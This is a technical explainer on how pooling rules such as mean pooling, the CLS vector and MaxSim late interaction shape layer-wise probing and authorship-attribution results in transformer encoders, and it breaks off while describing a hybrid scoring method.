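# Where transformer encoders concentrate information, and how the pooling rule changes the layer

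## Layers, token vectors and pooling rules

A transformer encoder is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and revises the vectors through a stack of layers in which every token can attend to every other. People use encoders to search, sort and compare texts, and other kinds of transformer to write them. Researchers often want to know at which layer information such as a passage's topic or its author's style is concentrated. To find out, they have to combine the token vectors, and the layer they identify depends on how they combine them.

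In authorship attribution, the task of deciding whether two passages share an author, the pooling rule affects both accuracy and the layer where the signal emerges. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024), in *HALvest-Contrastive*, trained several models from the same pretrained encoder, on the same academic papers, with the same loss, but with different ways of comparing passages. One model averages each passage's token vectors and compares the averages, while another compares the vectors token by token. On four-sentence passages, the averaging model placed the right match among its top 20 search results 12.1% of the time, and the token-by-token model did so 48.5% of the time. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, reported that in models of this kind the authorship signal emerged at about layer 10 with averaging and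 layer 16 with token matching. The averaging model in this second study also learned a weighting over layers, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the pooling rule. Still, the result suggests that the layer where the authorship signal emerges depends on the comparison step as well as the pretrained encoder.

### How an encoder builds token vectors

At layer 0 each token has only a starting vector, its embedding. Each later layer reads the current vectors, computes an update for every token, and adds it on:

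$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and the update $\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ can also depend on the vectors of other tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe text-generating models, but encoders have the same running sum. The attention part of a layer moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the rest of the layer works on each token separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Finding a piece of information at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that layer 12 did anything with it, since it may have been there since layer 2.

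The authorship studies use ModernBERT, whose base version has 22 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). The patching study counts 23 layers, probably because it includes the embedding output. Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to each other. In the rest, a token attends only to neighbours inside a 128-token window, so words at opposite ends of a long passage exchange information directly only in the full-attention layers. A curve plotted across layers might therefore bend at a full-attention layer simply because of the architecture.

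### From many vectors to one score

A readout is any rule that turns a layer's token vectors into a vector, a prediction or a score. A scorer is a readout that takes two texts and returns one similarity score. All the scorers here are based on cosine similarity, $\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}/(\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

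Mean pooling averages the $m$ token vectors of a text, and the scorer takes the cosine of two such averages:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad s_{\text{mean}}(a,p) = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^a, \bar{\mathbf{h}}^p)$$

The CLS readout skips the averaging. BERT-style encoders put a special token, CLS, at the start of every input, and the readout uses that token's vector for the whole text:

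$$s_{\text{CLS}}(a,p) = \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{CLS}}^a, \mathbf{h}_{\text{CLS}}^p)$$

This only works if the attention layers have carried whatever matters to that one position.

Late interaction keeps all the token vectors. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced it for search. The query and the document pass through the encoder separately and meet only at the end, which means that a search engine can compute its document vectors in advance. The scorer, MaxSim, finds for each token of one text its best match in the other, then adds up the matches:

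$$s_{\text{MaxSim}}(a,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{m_a}\max_{j}\,\cos(\mathbf{h}_i^a,\mathbf{h}_j^p)$$

*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes MaxSim as a soft form of keyword matching, because it would count the query's words that appear in the document if similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others.

The maximum distinguishes this formula from mean pooling. If an average over $j$ replaces it and the vectors have length 1, the double sum equals $m_a$ times the dot product of the two mean vectors, which is mean pooling except for a rescaling. Khattab and Zaharia tried that replacement in a smaller version of their model, and search quality fell. A single CLS vector also did considerably worse than MaxSim.

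Patch-level late interaction sits in between. It cuts the token sequence into groups of $n$ neighbours (token patches), averages within each, and applies MaxSim to the averages:

$$s_{\text{patch}}(a,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{P_a}\max_{j}\,\cos(\mathbf{p}_i^a,\mathbf{p}_j^p), \qquad \mathbf{p}_i = \frac{\mathbf{h}_{(i-1)n+1}+\cdots+\mathbf{h}_{in}}{n}$$

With $n=1$ this is MaxSim. With one patch covering the whole text it is mean pooling.

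Mean pooling can hide differences between passages. Suppose passage A has two token vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and passage B has (0.707, 0.707) twice. The mean of A is (0.5, 0.5) and the mean of B is (0.707, 0.707). These point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and mean pooling treats the passages as identical. MaxSim compares each token vector in A with its best match in B. Both matches score 0.707, for a total of 1.41, while A compared with itself would score 2, so MaxSim does detect the difference. Two-token patches miss it, because each passage becomes a single patch and the score is 1, the maximum.

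MaxSim isn't symmetric. If passage C has (1, 0) twice, the score from A to C is 1, and the score from C to A is 2. Shuffling a passage's token vectors changes neither the mean nor the MaxSim score, so word order affects both scorers only through what the encoder has already written into the vectors. Kulumba and colleagues credit MaxSim with preserving positional structure, which is true only in this indirect sense and equally true of the mean.

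Real encoders may suffer less from averaging than the example suggests. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often two texts have similar means but differently spread token vectors. Their score is $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the means and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the spreads, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Passages A and B, the contrived example above, score 0.25. Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396, which is worse. GTE-base, which starts from BERT and is then trained on matching and non-matching texts using the mean of their token vectors, averaged 0.018. Seven of the eight encoders trained this way improved on their starting model, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 got worse, rising from 0.242 to 0.313.

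That is decent evidence that training an encoder with mean pooling helps it work with mean pooling, but weaker evidence that token-level detail survives. In GTE-base, the token vectors of a text bunch tightly around their average, especially in later layers, so averaging them loses little because they are already nearly alike. Random Wikipedia pairs also tend to differ in topic, which makes their means easier to separate than those of two authors in the same academic field.

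### Triplets and the training loss

The authorship models learn from triplets: an anchor passage $a$, a positive $p$ by the same author or group of co-authors, and a negative $n$ by someone else. Kulumba and colleagues took the positive from a different paper than the anchor, and the negative from the same academic field, so that topic words would give little away. The loss, InfoNCE, rewards the model for scoring the positive above many negatives at once:

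$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{w_p}{w_p+\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}}w_k}, \qquad w_x = e^{\,s(a,x)/\tau}$$

The weight $w_x$ of passage $x$ grows with its score against the anchor. The set $\mathcal{N}$ holds the other passages in the training batch, about 256 per anchor in the main runs. The fraction is the positive's share of the total weight, and the loss falls as that share rises. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights.

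Any scorer $s$ fits into this formula, so scorers can be compared, but the same $\tau$ affects them differently. Kulumba and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout because MaxSim adds up one term per token and so produces large scores; they give 0.05 to 0.1 as typical for passage search. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at $\tau = 0.5$ even a positive scoring 1 against 256 negatives scoring −1 gets only about 18% of the total weight. Under MaxSim, with passages of roughly 130 tokens, an average gain of 0.02 per token multiplies the positive's weight by about 180. Some of the four-fold gap may therefore come from a temperature that suits one scorer and handicaps the other.

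### What "the layer where information sits" can mean

Most of the evidence about layers comes from linear probes and layer profiles. A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a property, such as average word length, from a frozen model's vectors. Training a probe at every layer gives a layer profile, a curve of probe accuracy against depth. A probe for a property of a whole text usually takes one vector per text, so researchers must choose a pooling rule to get that vector. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports profiles for CLS, last-token and mean readouts, starting from the embedding layer.

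Activation patching intervenes in a model by copying token vectors at one layer from a run on one input into a run on another. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. Recovery is the share of the first run's result that the patch restores.

Probes test whether a property can be decoded from a layer, while patching tests whether the model's output depends on what the layer holds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. It matters because information can remain in the residual stream after the model has finished using it, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that probes had found and measured the effect on the model's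 behaviour. They found that high probe accuracy did not reliably correspond to importance for the task.

A claim that authorship "sits at layer 10" could mean that a probe can decode it there. It could also mean that layer 10 supplies the best vectors for a particular readout, which is a question about performance, and the best layer can differ between models. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) varied the layer that feeds MaxSim in models that embed both images and text. jina-embeddings-v4 did best with its last layer, while a small Qwen model did best with layer 20 of 28, though its last layer was only 0.06 points behind. Or the claim could mean that the output starts to depend on authorship information at that depth, which requires an intervention to establish.

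Within a single model, the tokens from which a probe can read the answer may not be the ones that affect the model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image encoder to count black shapes, then probed and patched it. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS vector with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from another image changed the model's answer only in the final layers. For the tokens covering the shapes, probes recovered the count poorly in the middle layers, although patching one of these tokens could flip the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from them easily, but patching them had no effect.

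This result comes from one model on a toy task, and part of it follows from the design. If the classifier reads only the CLS vector, no other token can affect the answer after the last attention step. But this constraint also applies to text models, where the readout determines which vectors can affect the answer at the end and so shapes any map of where the model uses its information.

### Two ways pooling can act

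The pooling rule can change what a researcher reads from a frozen model and, if the encoder is trained through it, what the encoder learns. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives an example of each. Reimers and Gurevych first compared sentences by cosine, using BERT without further training. Averaged over seven test sets, the correlation with human similarity ratings (on a scale where 100 is perfect) was 54.81 for mean pooling and 29.19 for the CLS vector. With a trained classifier instead of cosine, the CLS vector reached 84.66% accuracy on a separate set of tasks, against 84.94% for the mean. A classifier can pick out the useful dimensions, whereas cosine weighs them all equally. When they trained the encoder through each pooling rule, it could adapt to the rule and the gap nearly closed, with scores of 80.78 for the mean and 79.80 for CLS on another test set.

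In the authorship models, most of MaxSim's advantage over mean pooling seems to come from using it in training. The encoder that Kulumba and colleagues trained with mean pooling ranks the right match in its top 20 for 12.1% of anchors. Scoring the same encoder's output with MaxSim, with no other change, raises the figure to 14.7%, while an encoder trained with MaxSim from the start reaches 48.5%. Changing the scorer after training therefore accounts for about 7% of the gap, and the rest appears only when MaxSim is used in training. A complete comparison would also need the reverse test, in which an encoder trained with MaxSim is scored with mean pooling. Still, these figures fit poorly with the conclusion Kulumba and colleagues reach in their later study, that the gap arises from where and how the scorer reads the encoder and not from what the encoder learns.

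## Probing frozen encoders under different pooling rules

A frozen encoder produces the same token vectors regardless of the pooling rule. If a property is easiest to read at layer 3 from the averaged vectors and at layer 11 from the CLS vector, the difference comes entirely from the readout. Text encoders often show such differences. On classification tasks, averaged vectors usually get within a point of their best accuracy in the first third of the layers, while CLS vectors seldom do. But the pattern doesn't extend to every property or every kind of model, and the headline figures for it mix different tasks and models.

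### From token vectors to a layer profile

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, credit Alain and Bengio with introducing probes in 2017 as a diagnostic tool for neural networks. For a text encoder, the procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the encoder, run every labelled text through it, and save the token vectors at every layer.
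2. At each layer, apply the pooling rule, so that each text becomes one vector.
3. Train a separate linear classifier for each layer to predict the label from that vector.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on texts that it didn't see in training.
5. Plot accuracy against layer number.

In symbols, the probe for layer $\ell$ picks the label $c$ with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\left(\mathbf{w}_c^{(\ell)}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} + b_c^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} = R\left(\mathbf{h}_1^{(\ell)},\ldots,\mathbf{h}_m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

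Here $R$ is the pooling rule, and training sets only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. Each pooling rule needs its own probes, 13 for a 12-layer encoder if we count the embedding layer.

Small differences in which tokens are averaged can affect the result. Odonnat and colleagues remove CLS and other special tokens before averaging, while *Reading Between the Layers* averages everything except padding, so its mean includes the CLS vector.

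The result also depends on which part of a layer the probe reads, so any "best layer" is the best for a particular part as well as a particular pooling rule. Most profiles use the residual stream at the end of each layer. Odonnat and colleagues also read the outputs of the attention, normalisation and feedforward parts, in more than 144,000 probe evaluations of image and language models. In the image models, picking the best layer of the residual stream recovered 31.9% of the improvement available from picking the best layer and part together. Reading the activations inside the feedforward part of the last layer recovered 41.9%. Those activations are generally longer vectors, which give a probe more features to use, so location may not explain the whole gain.

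### What probe accuracy needs beside it

Probe accuracy can show that a property is available in a layer's pooled vectors, but not that the model uses it. Even showing availability requires a baseline.

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a baseline that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds must be memorising words, so its accuracy on the real property may also come partly from memorising. This control works less well for properties of whole texts, because test texts rarely repeat training texts and so memorised labels don't help predict theirs.

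Another baseline replaces the encoder's trained weights with random ones. A random encoder still passes word identities up the residual stream, and a probe can predict a lot from them. Only the accuracy above this baseline reflects what the encoder learned.

The embedding layer gives a third baseline, and it treats the two readouts very differently. Leaving aside position information, a linear probe on the averaged embeddings computes

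$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)} + b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}(x_i) + b$$

where $\mathbf{e}(x_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token. Each word has a fixed score, and the probe averages the scores without regard to order. For sorting news stories by topic, that may be nearly enough. The CLS vector at layer 0, by contrast, is identical for every text, so a probe that reads it can only guess. The mean's profile therefore starts with a lead before any layer has done any work.

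### Syntax before semantics, and what became of it

In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT for a range of linguistic properties. They found that the properties became readable in roughly the order that older language-processing systems computed them, with parts of speech in the lower layers, then syntactic structure, then semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). In 2022 Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it didn't support such a tidy separation. They argued that depth alone was a poor explanation, and that an account of BERT should also consider token positions and random seeds.

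We can still loosely expect probes to do best in the middle or late-middle layers. But we can infer little about pooling from this, because the 2019 probes used vectors for the particular words or phrases in question rather than a single vector for the whole text.

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on either the CLS vector or the mean of the token vectors at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The three tasks were to detect two swapped neighbouring words, an out-of-place noun or verb, and two clauses in the wrong order. The mean generally gave higher accuracy on all three. RoBERTa's CLS vector did especially badly on clause order. They attributed this to RoBERTa's pretraining, which only teaches it to fill in missing words and does not train it to collect information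 about the whole sentence in that one token.

They then fine-tuned the encoders to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with a classifier that reads only the CLS vector, and probed again. In layers 7 to 12, accuracy at spotting swapped words rose by 3.4 to 5.4 points, depending on the encoder, when the probes read the CLS vector, but by only 0.7 to 1.7 points when they read the mean. Even with these gains, accuracy was not significantly higher than with the mean of the original encoders. Much of the information may therefore already have been in the token vectors, with fine-tuning moving it into the CLS vector. Someone who ran only the CLS probes might instead conclude that fine-tuning had taught the encoders about word order.

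### Peak layers in 25 models

*Reading Between the Layers* has much broader coverage, with 25 models of 66 million to 581 million parameters and 13 datasets in four tasks: classifying single texts, classifying pairs of sentences, rating the similarity of two sentences, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, dataset, readout and probe type, the researchers averaged the profile over three random seeds and recorded the layer where it peaked. This produced 617 peak layers, about half from linear probes and half from small two-layer networks.

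The study divides each model's depth into thirds and labels a peak early, middle or late by the third it falls in. Mean-pooled probes peaked early in 61.1% of runs and late in 29.2%, while CLS probes peaked early in 11.1% and late in 66.8%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The researchers used mean pooling only for classifying single texts but used the CLS readout for all four tasks, and the mix of models also differs. Three models from the T5 family, which pair an encoder with a text-generating decoder, account for 18 of the 88 early peaks under mean pooling. But those models also peaked early in all 18 classification runs that read the last token, so their early peaks aren't evidence that averaging has an effect. Text-generating models, which have no CLS token in BERT's sense, account for 24 of the 244 CLS runs. Eleven of those 24 runs peaked early, and excluding all 24 would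 lower the CLS figure to 16 of 220, or 7%.

The study's appendix has enough detail for fairer comparisons. Subtracting the other readouts from the task total gives an upper limit on the CLS peaks for classification, which the tables don't list directly.

| Runs compared | Readout | Early peaks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and models | Mean | 88 of 144 (61%) |
| All tasks and models | CLS | 27 of 244 (11%) |
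| Same 12 encoders, single-text classification | Mean | 54 of 96 (56%) |
| Same 12 encoders, single-text classification | CLS | At most 11 of 95 (12%) |
| Sentence-pair classification | Sentence-pair readout | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Sentence-pair classification | CLS | 3 of 79 (4%) |

When the encoders and task are the same, mean and CLS pooling differ nearly as much as in the headline figures. The sentence-pair readout, built from averages with a maximum mixed in, also peaks early more often than CLS does, though most of its peaks are in the middle or late. So the pooling rule shifts the peak, and the task affects how often averages peak early. The number of runs somewhat overstates the evidence because each encoder-dataset pair counts twice, once for each type of probe, so the 96 mean-pooled runs in the table represent 48 pairs.

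If a profile is nearly flat, a difference of a tenth of a point can also move its peak from layer 2 to layer 11. Only 14 of the 144 mean-pooled peaks fall in the middle third, as might happen if many profiles rose early and then stayed level. The study therefore also records the earliest layer within one percentage point of the best. Among the encoders with ordinary masked-word pretraining, 54% of mean-pooled runs peak early, but 88% have an early layer within a point of the peak. So in about a third of these runs, accuracy peaks later but is less than a point higher than at the best layer in the first third of the model.

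The two readouts differ more clearly on this measure. In single-text classification, an early layer comes within a point of the best layer in 83.2% of mean-pooled runs but only 20.6% of CLS runs. Mean pooling also gives better results overall. The CLS vector narrows the gap in late layers but usually doesn't close it. In 107 comparisons matched by model, dataset and probe type, the best mean-pooled layer beat the best CLS layer 96.3% of the time, by 8.3 points on average.

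*Reading Between the Layers* has thinner evidence for its claim that contrastive sentence encoders, which learn by comparing matching and non-matching texts, peak late under CLS and last-token readouts but early under mean pooling. The 91.7% rate of early peaks under mean pooling comes from 12 runs of two T5-based models, Sentence-T5 and Instructor. With last-token readout, these models peaked early in 4 of 12 runs, and they have no CLS runs. The other two contrastive encoders, BGE and MPNet, do have CLS runs, but at most 5 of their 12 mean-pooled runs peaked early. Plain T5 models peak early under either mean pooling or last-token readout, so the T5 base may explain much of the reported result.

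Two gaps in the controls matter especially for the early peaks. The study has no baseline with random labels or untrained weights, so some of the early accuracy may come from word identities that any encoder would pass along. Its appendix is also inconsistent about whether the embedding layer (layer 0) was included. In the T5 runs with mean pooling, the median peak is about one twelfth of the way up, right beside the embeddings. If layer 0 was included and scored lower, the first layer added something useful to the word count that mean-pooled embeddings provide. Otherwise, that word count might itself have been the best readout.

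The researchers also built a selector to choose a good layer without labels. It scores each layer by the geometry of its pooled vectors, such as how many directions they spread over, and adds a mild preference for layers about 80% of the way up. Across 383 encoder runs, it improved on the last layer by 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the best possible choice. The gain was 2.5 points with mean pooling and 0.6 with CLS, which is consistent with CLS probes already doing well near the last layer.

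### When averaging hides the answer

Mean pooling sometimes reveals information early, but it can also make a layer look empty when the information is there. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) found this in transformers that process EEG, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. The tokens represent stretches of signal instead of words. They probed every layer (which they call a block) of two models, either averaging the token vectors or concatenating them end to end into one long vector.

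The two readouts' scores can be far apart, as they are for NeuroRVQ, a 12-layer model. Each score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, at that readout's best layer.

| Task | Chance | Averaged | Concatenated | Best layer, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a brain response to a visual target | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.822 | Third |
| Telling apart two imagined movements | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.754 | Fourth |
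| Telling apart four performed movements | 0.250 | 0.349 | 0.627 | Third |

On the first two tasks, probes using averaging performed at or near chance at every layer. The properties were readable within the first four layers, so averaging alone would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't represent them. In the other model, REVE, the concatenated probes peaked later, between layers 9 and 21 of 22, depending on the task.

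A concatenated vector gives the probe many more weights to fit. For one task, the NeuroRVQ probe goes from 2,401 parameters to 614,401. Širca and colleagues checked whether the extra weights explained the gain by repeating the averaged vector until it was as long as the concatenated one. On the frozen model's final output, averaged over four tasks, NeuroRVQ scored 0.512 with the mean, 0.502 with the repeated mean and 0.725 with concatenation. The repeated mean is a limited control, since a linear probe can do almost nothing with many copies of a vector that it couldn't do with one. They also tested on people whose recordings weren't in the training data, which is better evidence against overfitting.

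Letting the probe learn a weight for each token didn't help either, scoring 0.504. This seems to be because any single weighted average discards information about where each token came from. In EEG, left-hand and right-hand movements differ partly in the balance of activity between the two sides of the head. Averaging over the whole scalp keeps what the tokens have in common but cancels much of the contrast between them.

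The lesson carries over to text only in part. Concatenation works for EEG because each position in the long vector stands for the same electrode and moment in every recording, but the seventeenth tokens of two essays don't correspond in this way. Still, a text encoder could also store a property as a contrast between tokens, and then a low mean-pooled profile would be weak evidence that the layer lacks the property.

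Širca and colleagues also removed the later layers, attached a new classifier that reads the concatenated tokens, and fine-tuned the shortened models. NeuroRVQ came close to its full performance with 6 of its 12 layers, and REVE with 14 of its 22. This fits the early probe results, but fine-tuning can change the remaining layers, so it doesn't show where the original models computed the useful features. The researchers suggest that accuracy may fall in NeuroRVQ's later layers because those layers specialise in the pretraining task, but they note that the probes can't establish this.

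### Different pooling, same layer

For some properties, changing the pooling rule hardly moves the peak layer. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained detectors to identify false answers from a text-generating model's token vectors. Each detector converts every token vector into 256 features, takes either the mean or the maximum of each feature over the answer, and scores the result. They trained a detector at every second layer and kept the one that did best on validation data.

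In the two smaller models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the mean and the maximum selected the same layer on all four question-answering datasets. So did a probe that reads only the last token. These layers lay between 40% and 45% of the way up. Only the 80-layer model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, showed differences:

| Readout | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ | BioASQ | LongFact++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76 | 34 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
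| Maximum | 32 | 34 | 34 | 30 | 20 |
| Last token | 36 | 38 | 36 | 50 | 4 |

The large exception is TriviaQA, where the selected layer was 76 under mean pooling and 32 under max pooling. Fujikawa and Sato attributed this to a flat validation curve, so the highest point means little. More generally, they found that moving one search step from the selected layer lowered the pooling detectors' AUC (a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) by a median of 0.5 points. But layers 32 and 76 are 22 steps apart. If flatness explains the gap, mean pooling must work about equally well over a wide range of layers or have two separate peaks of nearly the same height.

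Despite this agreement, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and question-answering dataset. A pooling rule can therefore affect how much a detector recovers without affecting which layer it recovers the most from.

### Why averages might peak early

*Reading Between the Layers* suggests that averaging makes evidence in individual tokens available in early layers, while the CLS vector lacks that evidence until later layers gather it there. The study doesn't test this explanation, but simple arithmetic shows why it could be true.

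Suppose that a text belongs to one of two equally common classes, and that each token gives a weak hint about which. Along the direction that the probe uses, a token's value is $+\delta$ for one class and $-\delta$ for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $m$ tokens leaves the hint at $\delta$. If the noise is independent from token to token, it shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With normally distributed noise, the probe's accuracy is

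$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{m}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.2\sigma$, one token gives the right answer 58% of the time and the average of 100 tokens gives it 98% of the time. Words in real texts aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but averaging could still turn many poor clues into a good one at the very first layer.

The CLS vector has to get information about the rest of the text through attention. One attention layer could in principle collect a rough average of the whole text, so this doesn't necessarily take many layers. The number it takes depends on whether pretraining encouraged the model to collect the information in the CLS vector. It also depends on the architecture, since most of ModernBERT's layers limit attention to nearby tokens.

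The fine-tuning result from Mosbach and colleagues fits this account, since training a classifier on the CLS vector improved the CLS probes much more than the mean-pooled ones. The EEG result limits the account, because averaging gathers evidence only when the tokens' signals agree, and it can destroy evidence that lies in the differences between tokens.

The hallucination detectors' results are harder to explain this way. The mean and the maximum both read every token, so the account gives no strong reason for their best layers to differ. But it does predict that the last-token probe's best layer should be later than theirs, and in the two smaller models it isn't. The answers in the question-answering data averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, so the last token had little to gather. There may also be no readable sign of falsehood in any token until the middle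 layers have compared the answer with information stored in the model, in which case no pooling rule could detect it earlier. In the largest model, the last-token probe did select a later layer than the maximum on all four question-answering datasets, by between 2 and 20 layers.

Longer answers should give a better test, but the results are mixed. On LongFact++, where the median answer is about 740 tokens long, the last-token probe selected layer 22 in the 8-billion-parameter model, while both pooling rules selected layer 12. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it selected layer 4, much earlier than the layer selected by either pooling rule. The last-token probe also performed poorly in both models, with AUCs of about 63 against 74 to 78 for the pooling detectors, so the layers it selected are weak evidence.

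A direct test would vary the number of tokens in the average, from one randomly chosen token per text to the mean of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole text. If mean pooling peaks early because it gathers information spread across tokens, probe performance should rise at earlier layers as more tokens are averaged, and a single ordinary token should lag much as CLS does. Another test would block the CLS token from attending to other tokens until a chosen layer. If CLS peaks late because it collects information slowly in the upper layers, blocking attention in the lower layers should reduce its probe performance only a little.

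Comparing different properties would also help. Swapping two neighbouring words leaves the average of the embeddings almost unchanged, so averaging at layer 0 provides little information for detecting the swap, and its early-layer advantage should disappear on that task. For topic, the advantage should be large and should appear even in an encoder with random weights.

An author's style probably resembles topic in this respect, because much of it consists of slight preferences spread over many common words. That would favour an early rise under mean pooling, although only probes on the authorship encoders could confirm it. MaxSim differs from both mean and CLS pooling because it uses every token but matches each one separately, before averaging can reduce the noise.

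## Matching tokens taken from different layers of a frozen model

MaxSim has no parameters to train, so researchers can apply it to the token vectors at any layer of a frozen model and measure how well the scores rank texts. Doing this at every layer gives a layer profile without training probes. Differences between models only partly explain why the resulting profiles disagree. In the most detailed study, the same token vectors gave either a nearly flat profile or a steep one, depending on which layer supplied a second, pooled score.

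### Token matching in BERT-style encoders

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of matching to grade machine translations. It averages the best matches instead of adding them up, and it combines the scores from both directions between the machine translation and a human reference, which removes MaxSim's asymmetry. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings, which was layer 9 of 12 in BERT-base, 18 of 24 in BERT-large and 10 of 12 in RoBERTa-base.

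The best layer can be much lower on another task. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) labelled pairs of answers to the same question as different, similar or equivalent in meaning, then scored the pairs. The first two layers of BERT-base worked best, although the choice of layer made little difference. Early layers may be enough here because shared words are a strong clue. On pairs with some words in common, the layer 2 scores correlated with the human labels at 0.61, compared with 0.60 for a simple measure of word overlap. The correlation fell to 0.27 on pairs with no words in common.

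Risch and colleagues also tested a sentence encoder trained to compare sentences using a single vector for each. Its last layer was far better for token matching than any other layer, even though the encoder was never trained to score tokens separately. The two encoders have different base models, so training may not fully explain the contrast. The choice of scorer at the last layer mattered much less than the choice of layer. Token matching at that layer reached correlations of 0.52 for pairs without shared words and 0.70 for pairs with them, compared with 0.48 and 0.69 for the cosine of the single vectors.

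### How pooled training changes the other tokens

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* makes a closer comparison, between a model trained for embedding and the model it started from. It proposes SMART, a method for adding token matching to models that embed text, photographs, scanned pages and video as single vectors. These models were built from text-generating transformers rather than classic encoders, so each token normally attends only to the tokens before it. The main one, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, therefore represents the whole input by the vector of its last token, an end-of-text marker.

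The researchers compared the 2-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the generative model it was built from. They took the last layer of each, left out the end-of-text vector, and scored the remaining tokens with MaxSim alone. In image retrieval, the embedding model ranked a right answer first (Hit@1) for 61.2% of queries, compared with 15.6% for the generative model. On visual documents such as scanned reports, the embedding model scored 68.7 and the generative model 7.9 on NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards right answers near the top of the first five results. The embedding model's training had directly scored only the end-of-text vector, so the improvement in the other tokens was a by-product.

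The study's explanation is that the training signal reaches every token that contributes to the end-of-text vector. This explanation holds for every layer except the last, which is the one the researchers used. In that layer, the loss depends only on the end-of-text vector, so the other tokens' vectors receive no gradient. Training can improve them only indirectly, through the earlier vectors they are computed from and the weights that all tokens share.

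Geometry may also play a part. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early text generator, the vectors of any two words point in almost the same direction on average. *SimCSE* (2021) argues that contrastive training spreads sentence vectors out. But a shared direction doesn't by itself spoil MaxSim. Suppose that every token vector is $\kappa\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{u}_i$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is common to all tokens, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the token's own part, and both have length 1 and are perpendicular. Then

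$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j) = \frac{\kappa^2+\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j}{\kappa^2+1}$$

With $\kappa = 3$, the cosine of two unrelated tokens rises from 0 to 0.9 and all differences between cosines shrink to a tenth, but the candidates stay in the same order. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that BERTScore values fell in a narrow range and that this did not affect rankings. Near-parallel vectors would harm the ranking only if their shared part varied between tokens or texts.

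Because the comparison covers only the last layer, it doesn't show whether pooled training created token vectors suited to matching or preserved vectors from the generative model's earlier layers through to the last layer. The last layers of a text generator have to predict the next token, so its best vectors for matching could well be in earlier layers. Running MaxSim at every layer of both models would distinguish these two explanations.

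### One set of tokens, two layer profiles

In the 2-billion-parameter embedding model, the tokens alone do worse than the end-of-text vector, by 61.2 to 74.9 on images and 68.7 to 79.3 on visual documents. SMART therefore adds the two scores:

$$s_{\text{hybrid}} = s_{\text{single}} + s_{\text{late}}$$

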